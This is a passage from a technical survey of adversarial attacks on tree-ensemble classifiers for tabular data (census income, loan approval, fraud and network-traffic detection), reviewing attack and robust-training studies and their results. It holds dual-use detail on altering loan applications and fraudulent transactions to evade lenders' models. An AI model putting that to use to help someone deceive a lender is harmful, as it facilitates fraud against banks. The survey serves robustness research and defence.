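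Changing the tolerance doesn't solve the problem, because occupation and marital status are categories with no small changes between them. Some features are also outside the person's control, such as the sampling weight, which the Census Bureau assigns. Adult also records education twice, as a label such as "Bachelors" and as a number, here 13. An attacker who changes only the number, to 14, creates an impossible record, but a tree that splits on the number will treat the person as having a master's degree.

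### Rules instead of distances

*TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) describes the attacker by a list of rewriting rules and a budget K. Each rule has a precondition, a permitted change and a cost. If feature f lies between a and b, the attacker may add any amount between δₗ and δᵤ to it at a cost of k. The attacker can combine and repeat rules in any order, as long as the total cost is at most K. A feature without a rule stays fixed, and a rule for raising a value does not also allow lowering it.

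The same kind of attacker appears in Calzavara, Lucchese and Tolomei (2019), in *Adversarial Training of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, and in *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2020), which translates the tree into a computer program in order to check it. The two 2019 studies use similar rules for the census data but price them very differently:

| Change | Cost in the boosting study | Cost in TREANT |
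|---|---|---|
| "Never worked" becomes "without pay" | 1 | 1 |
| Divorced or separated becomes never married | 1 | 1 |
| Any occupation becomes "other service" | 1 | 1 |
| Education one level lower | 1, at most twice | 20 |
| Four more working hours a week | 4, at most twice | 100 |
| Higher capital gain | 50 per $500, up to $2,500 | 50 for up to $2,000 |

Suppose a low-income applicant works 40 hours a week, has a capital gain of $4,600 and has no degree. A made-up ensemble has three trees. Tree A gives +1 above 45 hours and −1 otherwise. Tree B gives +1 above a capital gain of $5,000 and −1 otherwise. Tree C gives −0.5 to anyone without a degree. With the boosting study's prices, the attacker has these options:

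| Rules applied | Hours | Capital gain | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | $4,600 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Hours, once | 44 | $4,600 | 4 | −2.5 |
| Hours, twice | 48 | $4,600 | 8 | −0.5 |
| Capital gain, once | 40 | $5,100 | 50 | −0.5 |
| Hours twice and capital gain once | 48 | $5,100 | 58 | 1.5 |

Flipping the prediction uses at least 58 units of the attacker's budget, so an attacker with 15 fails and one with 150 succeeds. With the amounts TREANT assigns to each change, the same changes would use 250 units, more than twice the largest budget in that study. A budget can therefore be interpreted only alongside the amounts assigned to each change.

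Under the ℓ∞ distance, the two changes rank in the opposite order. If hours run from 1 to 99 and capital gains from 0 to $99,999, eight hours is a change of about 0.08 and $500 is a change of 0.005. A tolerance of 0.08 would let the attacker add about $8,000 to the capital gain and change the applicant's age by almost six years.

### Training boosted trees on the worst rewriting

The boosting study used only the census data, with about 27,000 records for training and 9,000 each for validation and testing. Its attacker wants a loan, so he alters only low-income records to make them look like high-income ones. Claiming less education or a job in "other service" would usually make a record look lower-income, so the rules for hours and capital gain probably account for most of the successful attacks.

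Every threshold in a tree comes from a value in the training data, so the algorithm can determine in advance all the boxes its trees could distinguish. For each training record, it therefore needs only one altered version per box the attacker can reach.

Ideally, training would minimise the largest loss among these versions. Gradient boosting requires the slope of the loss with respect to the model's score, and a maximum has no slope where two versions tie. Calzavara and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation, log Σ exp(wᵢ), where the wᵢ are the losses. For losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 3.0, this gives 3.13, close to the maximum. The worst version accounts for 87% of the slope, so the next tree mainly reduces the loss on that version.

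They compared this method with ordinary boosting and with adversarial boosting, which adds altered records to the training set, as in the digit study. Precision is the share of predicted high earners who are high earners, recall is the share of high earners the model finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Each pair of figures shows the result before the attack and then under an attack with a budget of 300, which is enough for every rule. The last two columns are estimates from precision and recall, assuming that a quarter of the records belong to high earners.

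| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy (estimate) | Correct low-income predictions flipped (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosting | 0.763, 0.625 | 0.635 | 0.693, 0.630 | 86%, 81% | 6.5% |
| Adversarial boosting | 0.842, 0.822 | 0.505 | 0.631, 0.626 | 85%, 85% | 0.5% |
| Adversarial training | 0.764, 0.653 | 0.663 | 0.710, 0.658 | 86%, 83% | 5% |

The attacker leaves high-income records alone, so recall does not change. Calzavara and colleagues prefer adversarial training because it has the best F1 with and without an attack. They object that adversarial boosting trains on so many altered low-income records that it predicts "low income" too often.

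But adversarial training stops few of the flips. Adversarial boosting stops nearly all of them but misses half the genuine high earners. It would be the better choice for a lender mainly concerned about applicants who exaggerate their income. The F1 score doesn't show this tradeoff because it combines the two kinds of mistake.

### How TREANT builds a tree

TREANT accounts for the attacker each time it splits a leaf. For a candidate threshold, it sorts the training records into those that always go left, those that always go right and those the attacker can send either way. It then finds the two leaf outputs that minimise the total loss, counting each record in the third group on the side where its loss is larger. If the loss function is convex, so is this total, and a numerical solver can minimise it without trying every way of assigning the third group to the two sides.

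That protects one split at a time, and a later split can give the attacker a new option. Calzavara and colleagues show this with seven records labelled −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. A threshold puts the first three on the left, but the attacker can push the record labelled 0 to the right.

| Tree | Leaf outputs | Worst-case squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split | −1 and 2 | 5.00 |
| Robust split | −1.5 and 1.6 | 3.70 |
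| Robust split, then an ordinary split on the right | −1.5, 1 and 2 | 3.75 |
| Robust split, then a constrained split on the right | −1.5, 1.5 and 2 | 3.00 |

After the robust split, the attacker's best move is to push the third record to the right. The next split uses a feature the attacker cannot change, and would send that record to a leaf with an output of 1, where its squared error would be 1. The attacker now does better to leave the record on the left, where its squared error is 2.25. The extra split looked like an improvement, but it has made the tree slightly worse under attack.

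TREANT prevents this with a constraint called attack invariance. The third record's error on the right must be at least 2.25, so the new leaf's output cannot go below 1.5. The attacker then gains nothing by changing plans, and the worst-case error falls to 3. The algorithm also tracks how much of the budget the attacker has already used on each record, so a change that uses much of it at one split leaves less for the next.

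### Accuracy as the budget grows

The TREANT experiments use three datasets: the census data, wine quality, and credit-card defaults (a different dataset from German credit). The census version has 45,222 records and 13 features. Calzavara and colleagues trained forests of up to 100 TREANT trees and attacked every model by trying one altered record for each reachable box, so the results are exact for this attacker.

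The table gives accuracy under attack on the census data, followed by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where random guessing scores 0.5. Each model was trained against the same attack budget used to test it.

| Budget | Adversarial boosting | Robust splitting | TREANT forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 85.0%, 0.902 | 81.3%, 0.883 | 85.0%, 0.897 |
| 60 | 78.3%, 0.827 | 81.0%, 0.871 | 84.5%, 0.894 |
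| 90 | 79.8%, 0.825 | 77.5%, 0.855 | 84.5%, 0.893 |
| 120 | 78.8%, 0.793 | 74.4%, 0.528 | 84.2%, 0.887 |

Robust splitting does no better at the largest budget than always predicting "low income", which would be right about 75% of the time. The TREANT forest loses less than one percentage point of accuracy between the smallest and the largest budget, but it has no advantage over adversarial boosting against the weakest attacker.

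A budget of 30 allows the three categorical changes and one step of education, 60 is enough to change capital gain, and only 120 allows extra working hours. The accuracy of adversarial boosting falls most between 30 and 60, from 85.0% to 78.3%, which suggests that capital gain is its weak point. On the census data, robust splitting was better than adversarial boosting on both measures at a budget of 60, although Calzavara and colleagues write that it is consistently worse.

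The study plots accuracy against the budget for ordinary forests and boosting but doesn't list the values. Across the three datasets, both become much less accurate under attack, though forests are usually more robust. Calzavara and colleagues suggest this is because boosting overfits more easily. The closest figures for undefended trees on census data are therefore the boosting results above, where accuracy fell from about 86% to 81% under the other rules for how much of the budget each change uses.

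Defenders rarely know the attacker's budget. A TREANT forest trained for the largest budget performs almost equally well against smaller ones, with a slight loss when there is no attack. Training for a budget well below the attacker's real one also gives nearly the best result. Neither experiment tests an attacker with a rule the defender did not think of, and overlooking a rule may be a more likely mistake than misjudging the budget.

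### Learning which records are consistent

Handwritten rules require someone to know which changes are plausible. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) learns some of this from the data. The attack looks for denial constraints, which are combinations of conditions that cannot all hold for two records. In Adult, for example, two people cannot have the same education label but different education numbers. If an attacker changes only the number, comparing the altered record with a real one that has the same label reveals the contradiction.

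CaFA works in three stages:

1. A database program finds constraints in the training set. It tolerates violations of up to 1%, so that a few faulty records do not hide a useful pattern, and the attack keeps the constraints that rank best for brevity and support in the data.
2. A gradient attack changes the record until the model misclassifies it. It scales each step to the feature's range, rounds whole-number features and keeps exactly one category active. It then repeats the attack, excluding the least useful feature each time, so that the final version changes as few features as possible.
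3. If the altered record breaks a constraint, a logic solver repairs it. The solver may change up to half the features, and a binary search keeps the number as low as possible, because each repair risks restoring the original prediction.

In the experiments, the attacker could change numerical features by up to a thirtieth of their range, which is about three hours for weekly working hours. This limit did not apply to categorical features.

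Mined constraints that are too loose let the attack produce records of impossible people, and ones that are too strict reject records of real people. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore measure how many real test records satisfy the constraints and how many deliberately broken records violate them.

They tested CaFA on Adult and two other datasets, against an ordinary neural network and TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) later used it against neural networks and kernel machines on the same three datasets. Neither study tested trees, and CaFA's second stage cannot run on them because it needs gradients. An altered record that fools a neural network might also fool a forest trained on the same data, but these experiments did not measure how often that happens.

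The other two stages do not depend on the type of model, so the same solver could repair records altered by a tree attack. The integer programme by Kantchelian and colleagues could include some of these constraints from the start, as it does for mutually exclusive categories, and would then find the smallest change that satisfies them.

### Flips caused by sex alone

Even without an attacker, changing one protected feature can flip a prediction. For example, a model might predict a high income for a man and a low one for a woman whose record is otherwise identical. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (Ranzato, Urban and Zanella, 2021) treats this as a robustness problem. A model is individually fair to a person if it gives the same prediction to everyone similar to that person. Unlike robust accuracy, individual fairness does not require the prediction to be correct.

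They use three main definitions of "similar" for Adult. The first lets only the person's sex change. The second lets numerical features change by up to 0.3 standard deviations, or 3.95 years for age. The third allows both kinds of change.

Their verifier, Silva, works out which leaves are reachable from the whole set of records similar to a given person's. For a forest, it searches combinations of leaves for two of these records with different predictions. The model is unfair to that person if Silva finds such a pair, and fair if it rules out every pair.

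As in the integer programme, exactly one of the columns for each categorical feature must be 1. Otherwise, Silva could report unfairness based on a person who does not exist, such as one with zeros in both the "male" and "female" columns.

Their training method, FATT, uses a genetic algorithm to produce a single tree. The algorithm keeps a population of 32 trees, swaps branches between them, randomly grows or prunes them, and favours those with the best weighted sum of accuracy and fairness. The table gives the results on Adult's 15,060 test records. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on high earners and on low earners.

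| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Fair when sex changes | Fair when numbers change | Fair when both change | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.8% | 70.3% | 91.7% | 85.4% | 77.5% | 1,427 |
| Ordinary tree | 85.3% | not given | not given | not given | 77.6% | 270 |
| Ordinary tree, limited to FATT's size | 84.8% | not given | not given | not given | 87.5% | 47 |
| FATT tree | 80.8% | 61.9% | 100% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 43 |

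Changing only the recorded sex flips the forest's prediction for 8.3% of the test records, or about 1,250 people. FATT removes these flips. Its results are the same whether or not sex may change along with the numeric features, so its trees probably never split on sex. Deleting the sex column before training would also remove the flips.

Part of FATT's fairness comes from predicting "low income" more often. A model that always predicted "low income" would be perfectly fair by this definition and have an accuracy of 75.4%. The forest correctly classifies about 46% of high earners and the FATT tree about 25%, as calculated from their accuracy and balanced accuracy. The effect is more extreme on German credit, where the FATT tree has two leaves and an accuracy of 72%, compared with 71% for always predicting "good risk".

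The third row of the table is more useful in practice. Ranzato and colleagues trained ordinary trees with the depth and minimum leaf size found by FATT. This lowered accuracy by half a percentage point and gave more than half of FATT's fairness improvement over an ordinary tree. The forest is a weak baseline because it is less accurate than a single ordinary tree and may have been poorly tuned.

Flipping one column is also an imperfect test of discrimination. Adult has a relationship feature with values such as "husband" and "wife", so changing only a married man's sex produces a female husband. The forest may change its prediction for that impossible record yet give real women the same predictions as men with similar jobs and education. Conversely, the FATT tree could pass the test perfectly while using "husband" as a substitute for sex.

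### Asking about every possible input

These results all depend on which people are in the test set. Two formal studies instead search the whole input space, including records nobody has collected.

Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, look for places where the output goes down and back up, or up and back down, as one feature rises. On the census data, a glitch would be a model that predicts a high income at 40 working hours, a low one at 41 and a high one again at 42. For three points x⁻ < x < x⁺ that differ in one feature, the size of a glitch is

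min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / (x⁺ − x⁻)

This measure is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer points. Two reversals within a short distance are harder to justify than a single flip, which may be legitimate because every classifier must change its prediction somewhere.

Finding glitches is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. Chandra and colleagues extend the integer programme by Kantchelian and colleagues, using three copies of its variables, one for each point in a glitch. No starting record is fixed, so the solver searches for all three points.

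They did not test Adult, but they found glitches in almost every model they tried, including ones with robust training. On the breast cancer dataset, the largest glitch was 0.07 in an undefended model and 0.018 in a robust one. On the diabetes dataset, it was 0.112 in the undefended model and 0.022 in the robust one. Robust training made almost no difference on two larger datasets.

Their main example comes from a model trained on the diagnostic breast cancer measurements. As the mean concave points of the nuclei rise from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then 0.0539, the predicted probability of cancer goes from 0.80 to 0.29 and back to 0.71. Three oncologists confirmed that this makes no medical sense. But the published record also has a standard error of −0.6 for the radius, and a standard error cannot be negative. The model's behaviour is still strange, but no patient could have this record, so a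 search over all inputs needs consistency constraints at least as much as an attack does.

Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, count how many of an ensemble's boxes are sensitive to changes in chosen features. A box is sensitive if another box matches it on every feature except the chosen ones, lies within a set number of threshold crossings, and differs in score by more than a set amount.

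In their small example, one feature has thresholds at 3 and 4 and the other at 2 and 3, which makes nine boxes. When the second feature is below 2, moving the first from just above 3 to just below it changes the score from −15 to 70. If one threshold crossing is allowed and the score must change by at least 80, only those two of the nine boxes are sensitive.

Real ensembles have far too many boxes to list, so the program XCount divides the problem by the values of the chosen features and estimates the total by sampling. In the experiments, it guaranteed a count within 10% of the true one with 90% confidence. Of 509 problems from Adult models with 10 to 100 trees, it finished 345 within half an hour each, while a direct exact count finished 68.

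Naik and colleagues also used Adult to test whether regularisation reduces sensitivity. They trained models with 20 to 40 trees and increased a penalty on large leaf outputs, which also discourages unnecessary splits. The number of sensitive boxes tended to fall as the penalty rose, while accuracy stayed at about 86%. Their precision and recall figures imply that about 16% of the records had the positive label, rather than the usual quarter, so the results may come from an unusual version of the dataset.

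The count doesn't measure the share of people affected, because a box that contains thousands of census records counts as much as one that describes a 17-year-old widow with a doctorate. A large change in score also may not flip the prediction. A model could therefore have fewer sensitive boxes than another but treat more real people differently because of their sex.

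## German credit and lending data: which changes count as small

A bank clerk reading a loan application pays more attention to some fields than to others. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) used this idea to measure the size of a change. In their example, an applicant is willing to lie to get a loan. The bank will probably check his income, so it is safer for him to lie about something minor, such as how many pets he owns.

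### Weighting changes by importance

The measure multiplies each change by a weight for the feature's importance:

d(r) = ‖r ⊙ v‖²

Here r is the list of changes, v is the list of weights, and ⊙ means multiplying the two feature by feature. Suppose income has a weight of 0.9 and the number of pets a weight of 0.1, and both features run from 0 to 1. Raising income by 0.1 gives a weighted change of 0.09, while raising the number of pets by 0.5 gives 0.05. Ballet and colleagues base the weights on how strongly each feature correlates with the outcome, as a stand-in for what an expert would check.

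The LowProFool attack minimises L(x + r, t) + λ‖r ⊙ v‖. The first term is the model's loss for the target t, the decision the applicant wants. The second penalises noticeable changes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The attack takes gradient steps, keeps each feature within the range found in the data, and returns the least noticeable version that flips the prediction.

The LowProFool experiments attacked a neural network. LowProFool needs gradients, so it cannot run on a tree ensemble. The experiments also dropped categories with no natural order, which would include loan purpose, and treated whole numbers as continuous. The table gives LowProFool's German credit results on 250 test records, alongside those of two attacks designed for images.

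| Attack | Success rate | Average ℓ2 change | Average weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LowProFool | 94% | 0.344 | 0.039 |
| DeepFool | 100% | 0.210 | 0.076 |
| FGSM | 19% | 19.69 | 5.683 |

LowProFool's changes are 64% larger than DeepFool's by ordinary distance but only about half as large by weighted distance. Each attack does best on the measure it is designed to minimise, and no loan officer looked at the altered records, so this comparison cannot show which changes a loan officer would miss.

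*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) judged attacks by four other measures and ranked LowProFool the most noticeable of the three attacks that had no fixed tolerance. LowProFool tended to make larger changes than the other two to features whose values normally vary little. An unusual value can look odd even in a feature that has little to do with repayment, such as the number of pets an applicant owns.

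Importance weights could also help attack tree models. If we knew which changes loan officers notice, we could set the weights to match, and the integer programme by Kantchelian and colleagues could then solve exactly for the least noticeable change that flips a prediction.

### Boosted trees on German credit

*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* by Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) is the closest counterpart for attacks on trees. They trained XGBoost on German credit and treated a bad risk who gets a loan like an undetected fraud. The model gives each application a risk score between 0 and 1. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, it caught only 38% of the bad risks in the validation data, so they lowered the cut-off to 0.192.

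The stricter model rejected 82 of about 90 bad risks in the test set, but only 42.5% of the applicants it rejected were bad risks, so it also rejected roughly 111 of the 210 good risks. The attacks started from the 82 correctly rejected applications.

Cartella and colleagues used three attacks (Boundary, HopSkipJump and ZOO) from a software toolbox intended mainly for images. Without adaptation, all three had a success rate of 0%, because the toolbox used a cut-off of 0.5 and stopped as soon as the risk score fell below it, while the model still rejected applications with scores above 0.192. Once the attacks used the real cut-off, all three had a success rate of 100%. This increase came from correcting the attacks' settings, so it is little evidence of how robust the trees were.

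Many of the altered applications contained impossible values, such as a fraction in a yes/no field. Cartella and colleagues added three further adaptations, one after another:

- The attack rounds whole numbers, removes negative amounts and keeps exactly one category active.
- A custom distance discourages changes to fields that people check. They assumed that investigators check 10 of the 20 fields, including the loan's purpose and amount.
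- The attack cannot change age, credit history, guarantors, or personal status and sex.

The attack's success rate stayed at 100% throughout. The last three columns show the average number of checked fields the attack changed per application (the published totals divided by 82).

| Attack | Impossible values at first | Realistic values only | With custom distance | With locked fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
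| Boundary | 47.6% | 7.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| HopSkipJump | 87.0% | 6.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| ZOO | 1.6% | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The custom distance separates what people check from what the model uses. It multiplies each change by αh + β[(1 − h)(1 − v) + hv], where h is 1 for a checked field and 0 otherwise, and v is the field's importance to the model. With α and β both set to 0.5, for example, the weights are:

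| Field | Important to the model (v = 0.9) | Unimportant (v = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Checked | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The changes that count as smallest are to fields that strongly affect the model's output but that nobody checks. Changing an unchecked field that has little effect on the output counts as a larger change, because it would probably achieve nothing.

These attacks had no tolerance, so they could change 16 of the 20 fields by any amount. That is almost enough to turn one applicant into another, so a 100% success rate is unsurprising. In Gerlach and colleagues' experiments, an attacker with a tolerance of 0.06 reduced an ordinary forest's accuracy on German credit only from 73% to 70%. The models and the coding of categories also differ, but the size of the permitted changes probably explains most of the contrast.

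In one example, changing only the applicant's checking account status lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127 and got the loan approved. The status changed from a balance below 200 marks to no checking account. Cartella and colleagues consider such a change highly imperceptible, but the field describes an account at the lending bank, so a clerk could look it up.

They also tested a fraud-detection system in commercial use, on data they could not disclose. They built a substitute model, altered 44 fraudulent transactions to fool it, and submitted them to the real system. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and automatically accepted six (13.6%). That acceptance rate is a more realistic estimate of what an outsider can achieve than the 100% success rate on German credit, though it comes from only 44 transactions.

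### A success rate of 96% with no tolerance

In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) attacked models trained on a different dataset, for approving credit cards. Their attack reads only the predicted label, and it flipped about 96% of predictions for all three tree ensembles they tested:

| Model | Accuracy before the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 80.9% | 95.9% |
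| XGBoost | 80.3% | 95.8% |
| CatBoost | 82.1% | 96.1% |

The attack ranks features by their SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and changes the highest-ranked ones most often. It adds a random amount to a numerical feature and moves the result back into the permitted range if necessary. It replaces a category with another valid one, giving priority to those with a similar SHAP value.

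The attack makes larger and larger changes to a record until its label flips. It then repeatedly tries points between the last version that kept the label and the first that flipped, to get close to the decision boundary. Finally, it moves one feature at a time back towards its original value and keeps each move that preserves the flip.

SHAP values normally come from the model's scores or from the trees themselves, so the attack may need access to more than the predicted labels. They also measure how much a feature's current value contributed to the model's output, so the attacker can't tell from them whether raising or lowering the feature would help.

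The larger problem is that Kazoom and colleagues report neither a tolerance nor the final size of the changes. They give a step size of 0.1 and a limit of ten iterations, and on the credit data the attack used all ten on average. A category can change completely in one step, and if each step moves one numeric feature by a tenth of its range, ten steps could move a number across that whole range.

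Another test in the paper suggests that the changes were large. With a step size of 0.3, the attack still needed more than seven iterations to flip every prediction of the forest on the credit data. If the step size is again read as a fraction of a feature's range, those steps add up to more than twice the full range. An earlier black-box attack flipped only 32% of a decision tree's predictions on these data, compared with 96% here, but without the sizes of the changes, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from a better search.

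Success rates of 100% on two of their other datasets are even harder to interpret, because changing the input can change the correct answer. Balance-Scale describes the weights on a pair of scales and their distances from the centre, and the task is to predict which side tips. Moving a weight can tip the scales the other way, in which case the new prediction is correct. In their noughts-and-crosses data, changing one square can likewise change who has won.

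### One flipped answer

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) limited each change to one yes/no feature per record. Their paper, *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, studies the Rashomon set, the many different models that fit a dataset almost equally well. They attacked small trees individually on COMPAS, which is used to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, and on two credit datasets, one on card defaults and one from the FICO credit-risk challenge.

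On the card-default data, one flip per record cut accuracy by at least 60 percentage points for every tree except one. A drop that large would take a tree from 70% accuracy to 10% or less.

The flips are much larger than they sound, because the algorithm that finds these trees accepts only yes/no features. Hsu and colleagues therefore fitted a small boosted ensemble first and used its thresholds to define those features. One feature might record whether an applicant uses less than 30% of their available credit. Flipping it could mean going from 29% to 31% or from 5% to 95%, and the two can't be told apart in the converted data. On a scale from 0 to 1, either counts as a change of 1, the largest possible ℓ∞ distance.

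The yes/no columns are also the ones that were most useful to an ensemble for separating the classes, and a small tree uses only a few of them. Some flips may be impossible. If one column records that an applicant uses less than 30% of their credit, and the attack flips another to record that they use at least 50%, no real applicant could match both columns.

Hsu and colleagues proved that this weakness is hard to avoid in rule lists, a simpler relative of decision trees. Suppose a lender's first rule is "if the applicant has missed a payment, reject". Changing that one answer to yes gets any applicant rejected, however good the rest of the application. In an ensemble, many trees may not use the altered feature, so the 60-point drop doesn't carry over to random forests or boosted trees.

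An attack on one tree often fails on a different tree that is equally accurate. On four of six datasets, trees whose predictions differed more from the attacked tree's did better on the altered records, with a correlation above 0.7. A lender that discovers an attack could therefore switch trees, but this helps only until the attacker targets the new tree, because almost every tree failed when Hsu and colleagues attacked it directly.

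### What a change costs and what a flip earns

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, measure changes in money. Their first kind of attacker has a fixed budget, much like the attacker in TREANT, whose list of permitted changes gives each a cost. The second kind also considers what a successful attack would earn. The attacker's profit, or utility, is

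u = g(x) − c(x, x′)

where g is the gain from a flipped prediction and c is the total cost of the changes. The attacker goes ahead only if the profit is at least τ, so each record has its own budget, g(x) − τ.

For example, a fraudster may need to spend $300 on a stolen account and a new device to get a payment approved. The fraudster would lose $100 on a $200 payment but make $1,700 on a $2,000 payment. Under a fixed budget of $300, both approvals count as equally serious.

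On data about Twitter bots, an attack with a budget of $1,000 flipped 80% of predictions, averaged over logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network. When the attack could cost no more than the attacker would gain, it flipped only 22%.

The attack changes one feature at a time, choosing the change that moves the score furthest per dollar. It uses the model's scores, so it works on trees. Compared with the cheapest changes that flip the model's decision, which a separate search found, the attack's changes cost the same in the median case, 1.8 times as much on average, and more than 100 times as much for a few records. Its success rates within a budget may therefore be too low.

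Kireev and colleagues also used HomeCredit, a dataset of about 300,000 home loan applicants. They assumed that an applicant could change 28 of the 33 features, including the time of the appointment. Successful attacks on boosted trees and the neural network brought an average profit of $400,000 to $600,000. This figure depends heavily on how much of the loan counts as profit, since a borrower who intends to repay gains much less than one who does not.

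Removing the 28 features that applicants can change would stop these attacks, but it would also lower the models' average accuracy from 68.0% to 55.6%. Guessing gives about 50%, so most of the models' advantage over guessing comes from those features.

Kireev and colleagues' defence trains on altered records and needs gradients, so they could apply it only to neural networks. On HomeCredit, training with the same attack budget for every record hardly reduced the profits of an attacker who considers gains, and in one case increased them. Basing the budget on each record's gain worked better, and also helped against attackers with a fixed budget. Robust training for trees could likewise protect large loans against more expensive changes than it does small loans.

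### Realism and the worst case

Kireev and colleagues reject distance between records as a measure of what attackers can do. It is unclear whether raising a payment from $200 to $201 is imperceptible, and even less clear whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is. Imperceptibility may also be irrelevant, because if a fraudster can raise the payment from $200 to $2,000 and still get it approved, the bank loses more money even if the change would be obvious to a person comparing the records.

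The main argument for distances is that they give a worst case. If an exact attack proves that no change within a tolerance of 0.06 flips a prediction, then no realistic change within that tolerance can flip it either. Kireev and colleagues reason in the same way about costs. A defender needs only a lower bound on the cost of each change, because a model that withstands an attacker who pays those minimum costs also withstands the real attacker, who pays at least as much.

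This argument supports a proof of robustness much better than a claim of weakness. When an attack changes the prediction, the altered record may describe an applicant who could not exist, so a high robust error can make the model look more vulnerable than it is.

The proof also covers only changes within the tolerance, and a lie on a form can exceed it. The change in checking-account status that got a loan approved has an ℓ∞ distance of 1 if each category has its own column, or 0.67 if the four categories are numbered in order and scaled from 0 to 1. A model could withstand every change up to 0.06 and still approve anyone who misstates that field. Raising the tolerance to 0.67 for every feature would cover the lie, but it would also allow implausible changes to the other features.

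Setting a separate limit for each feature, as in cost-aware training, solves much of this problem. A bank could assume that an attacker can make any change to fields the bank does not verify, small changes to amounts it checks roughly, and no changes to its own records. An exact attack would still find the worst case, but for an attacker whose options resemble a real applicant's.

### Attacks and advice to applicants

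A rejected applicant may want to know what would have led to approval. The standard answer is a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to the application that would alter the decision. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives the example of telling an applicant that they would have received the loan if their income had been $1,000 higher.

Finding the best advice for an applicant is nearly the same optimisation problem as finding an attack. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) defines the best advice under a tree ensemble as the nearest point in any box with a different label. The distance to that point is the size of the smallest change that flips the prediction. The method computes the ensemble's boxes in advance, so it can quickly look up the nearest one with a different label for each applicant.

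Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, use mixed-integer programming, as Kantchelian and colleagues did for attacks. Their method needs far less computation than earlier mixed-integer programmes and finds provably optimal explanations within seconds, even for large ensembles. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) compares it with other exact methods, including constraint programming and logic solvers, on ten datasets. Lucic, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2019), in *FOCUS*, replace the trees with a smooth approximation and follow its gradient. This works with several distance measures but does not guarantee the smallest change.

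Advice is useless if it tells someone to become younger or to reach a combination of income, job and savings that hardly anyone has. Parmentier and Vidal therefore let the user fix features or limit how they may change. To keep the result plausible, they add an isolation forest, a set of random trees that separates unusual records from the rest after only a few splits. Because the isolation forest also consists of trees, the same programme can require the new record to have a low outlier score. An attacker could add the same constraint to avoid suspicion.

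An applicant who follows the advice and earns another $1,000 may then be more likely to repay, but a forger who changes the payslip remains the same risk. The permitted changes also differ, because an honest applicant cannot undo a missed payment, while a forger can leave it off the form if the bank has no record of it.

An attacker also only needs to get just past a threshold, but advice to an applicant should leave some margin. The applicant's income may end up slightly lower than planned, or the bank may retrain its model before the next application.

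Robust training increases the smallest change to an application that flips the model's decision. This makes forgery harder, but it can also require honest applicants to improve more before the model approves them. If a lender tells rejected applicants exactly what to change, a forger can learn which fields to alter and by how much.

Advice can also mislead the applicant if the model relies on a feature that does not affect repayment. An applicant who followed the one-field flip on German credit as advice would close their checking account. The model would then approve the loan, but closing the account would not help the applicant repay it.

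## Phishing and network traffic: why tests in 2026 disagree

Several 2026 studies attacked tree ensembles that detect phishing websites or malicious network traffic, and their results differ widely. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, changing each feature by less than 0.2 standard deviations cut a random forest's accuracy on one traffic dataset to nearly zero. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, allowed larger changes on another dataset, and a random forest and XGBoost still detected about 99% of the attacks.

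In network data, a record is usually a flow, which summarises one connection between two machines. Typical features are the connection's duration and the number of packets and bytes sent in each direction.

### How three black-box attacks search a tree ensemble

ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimization, estimates the slope of a model's output by experiment. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks on neural networks, gives the formula for one feature:

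slope ≈ (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h

Here f is the model's output and h is a small change to that feature. ZOO then moves the feature in the direction that helps the attacker.

The earlier ensemble of three trees, with thresholds at 0.50 on x1, 0.40 on x2 and 0.10 on x3, shows why this fails. For the record (0.52, 0.45, 0.90) and h = 0.001, ZOO tries x1 = 0.521 and x1 = 0.519 and gets a score of 2.5 both times, so it estimates a slope of 0. The same happens for the other two features, so ZOO has no direction to follow. It can succeed if h is large enough to cross a threshold, which may be why it worked on German credit.

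Like Andriushchenko and Hein's cube attack, Square Attack makes random changes as large as the tolerance allows and keeps the ones that help. It doesn't estimate a slope. With a tolerance of 0.06, it might lower x1 to 0.46, which cuts the score to 0.5, and then lower x2 to 0.39, which flips the prediction.

HopSkipJump, which *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) introduced, uses only the predicted label. It repeats three steps:

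1. It starts from a record with the opposite label, such as (0.10, 0.10, 0.90), and repeatedly halves the distance to the original until it reaches the boundary between the two labels. Here that is at about (0.46, 0.40, 0.90), a change of 0.06.
2. It tries small random changes around that point. Only the ones that lower x2 give the negative label, so it concludes that x2 matters there.
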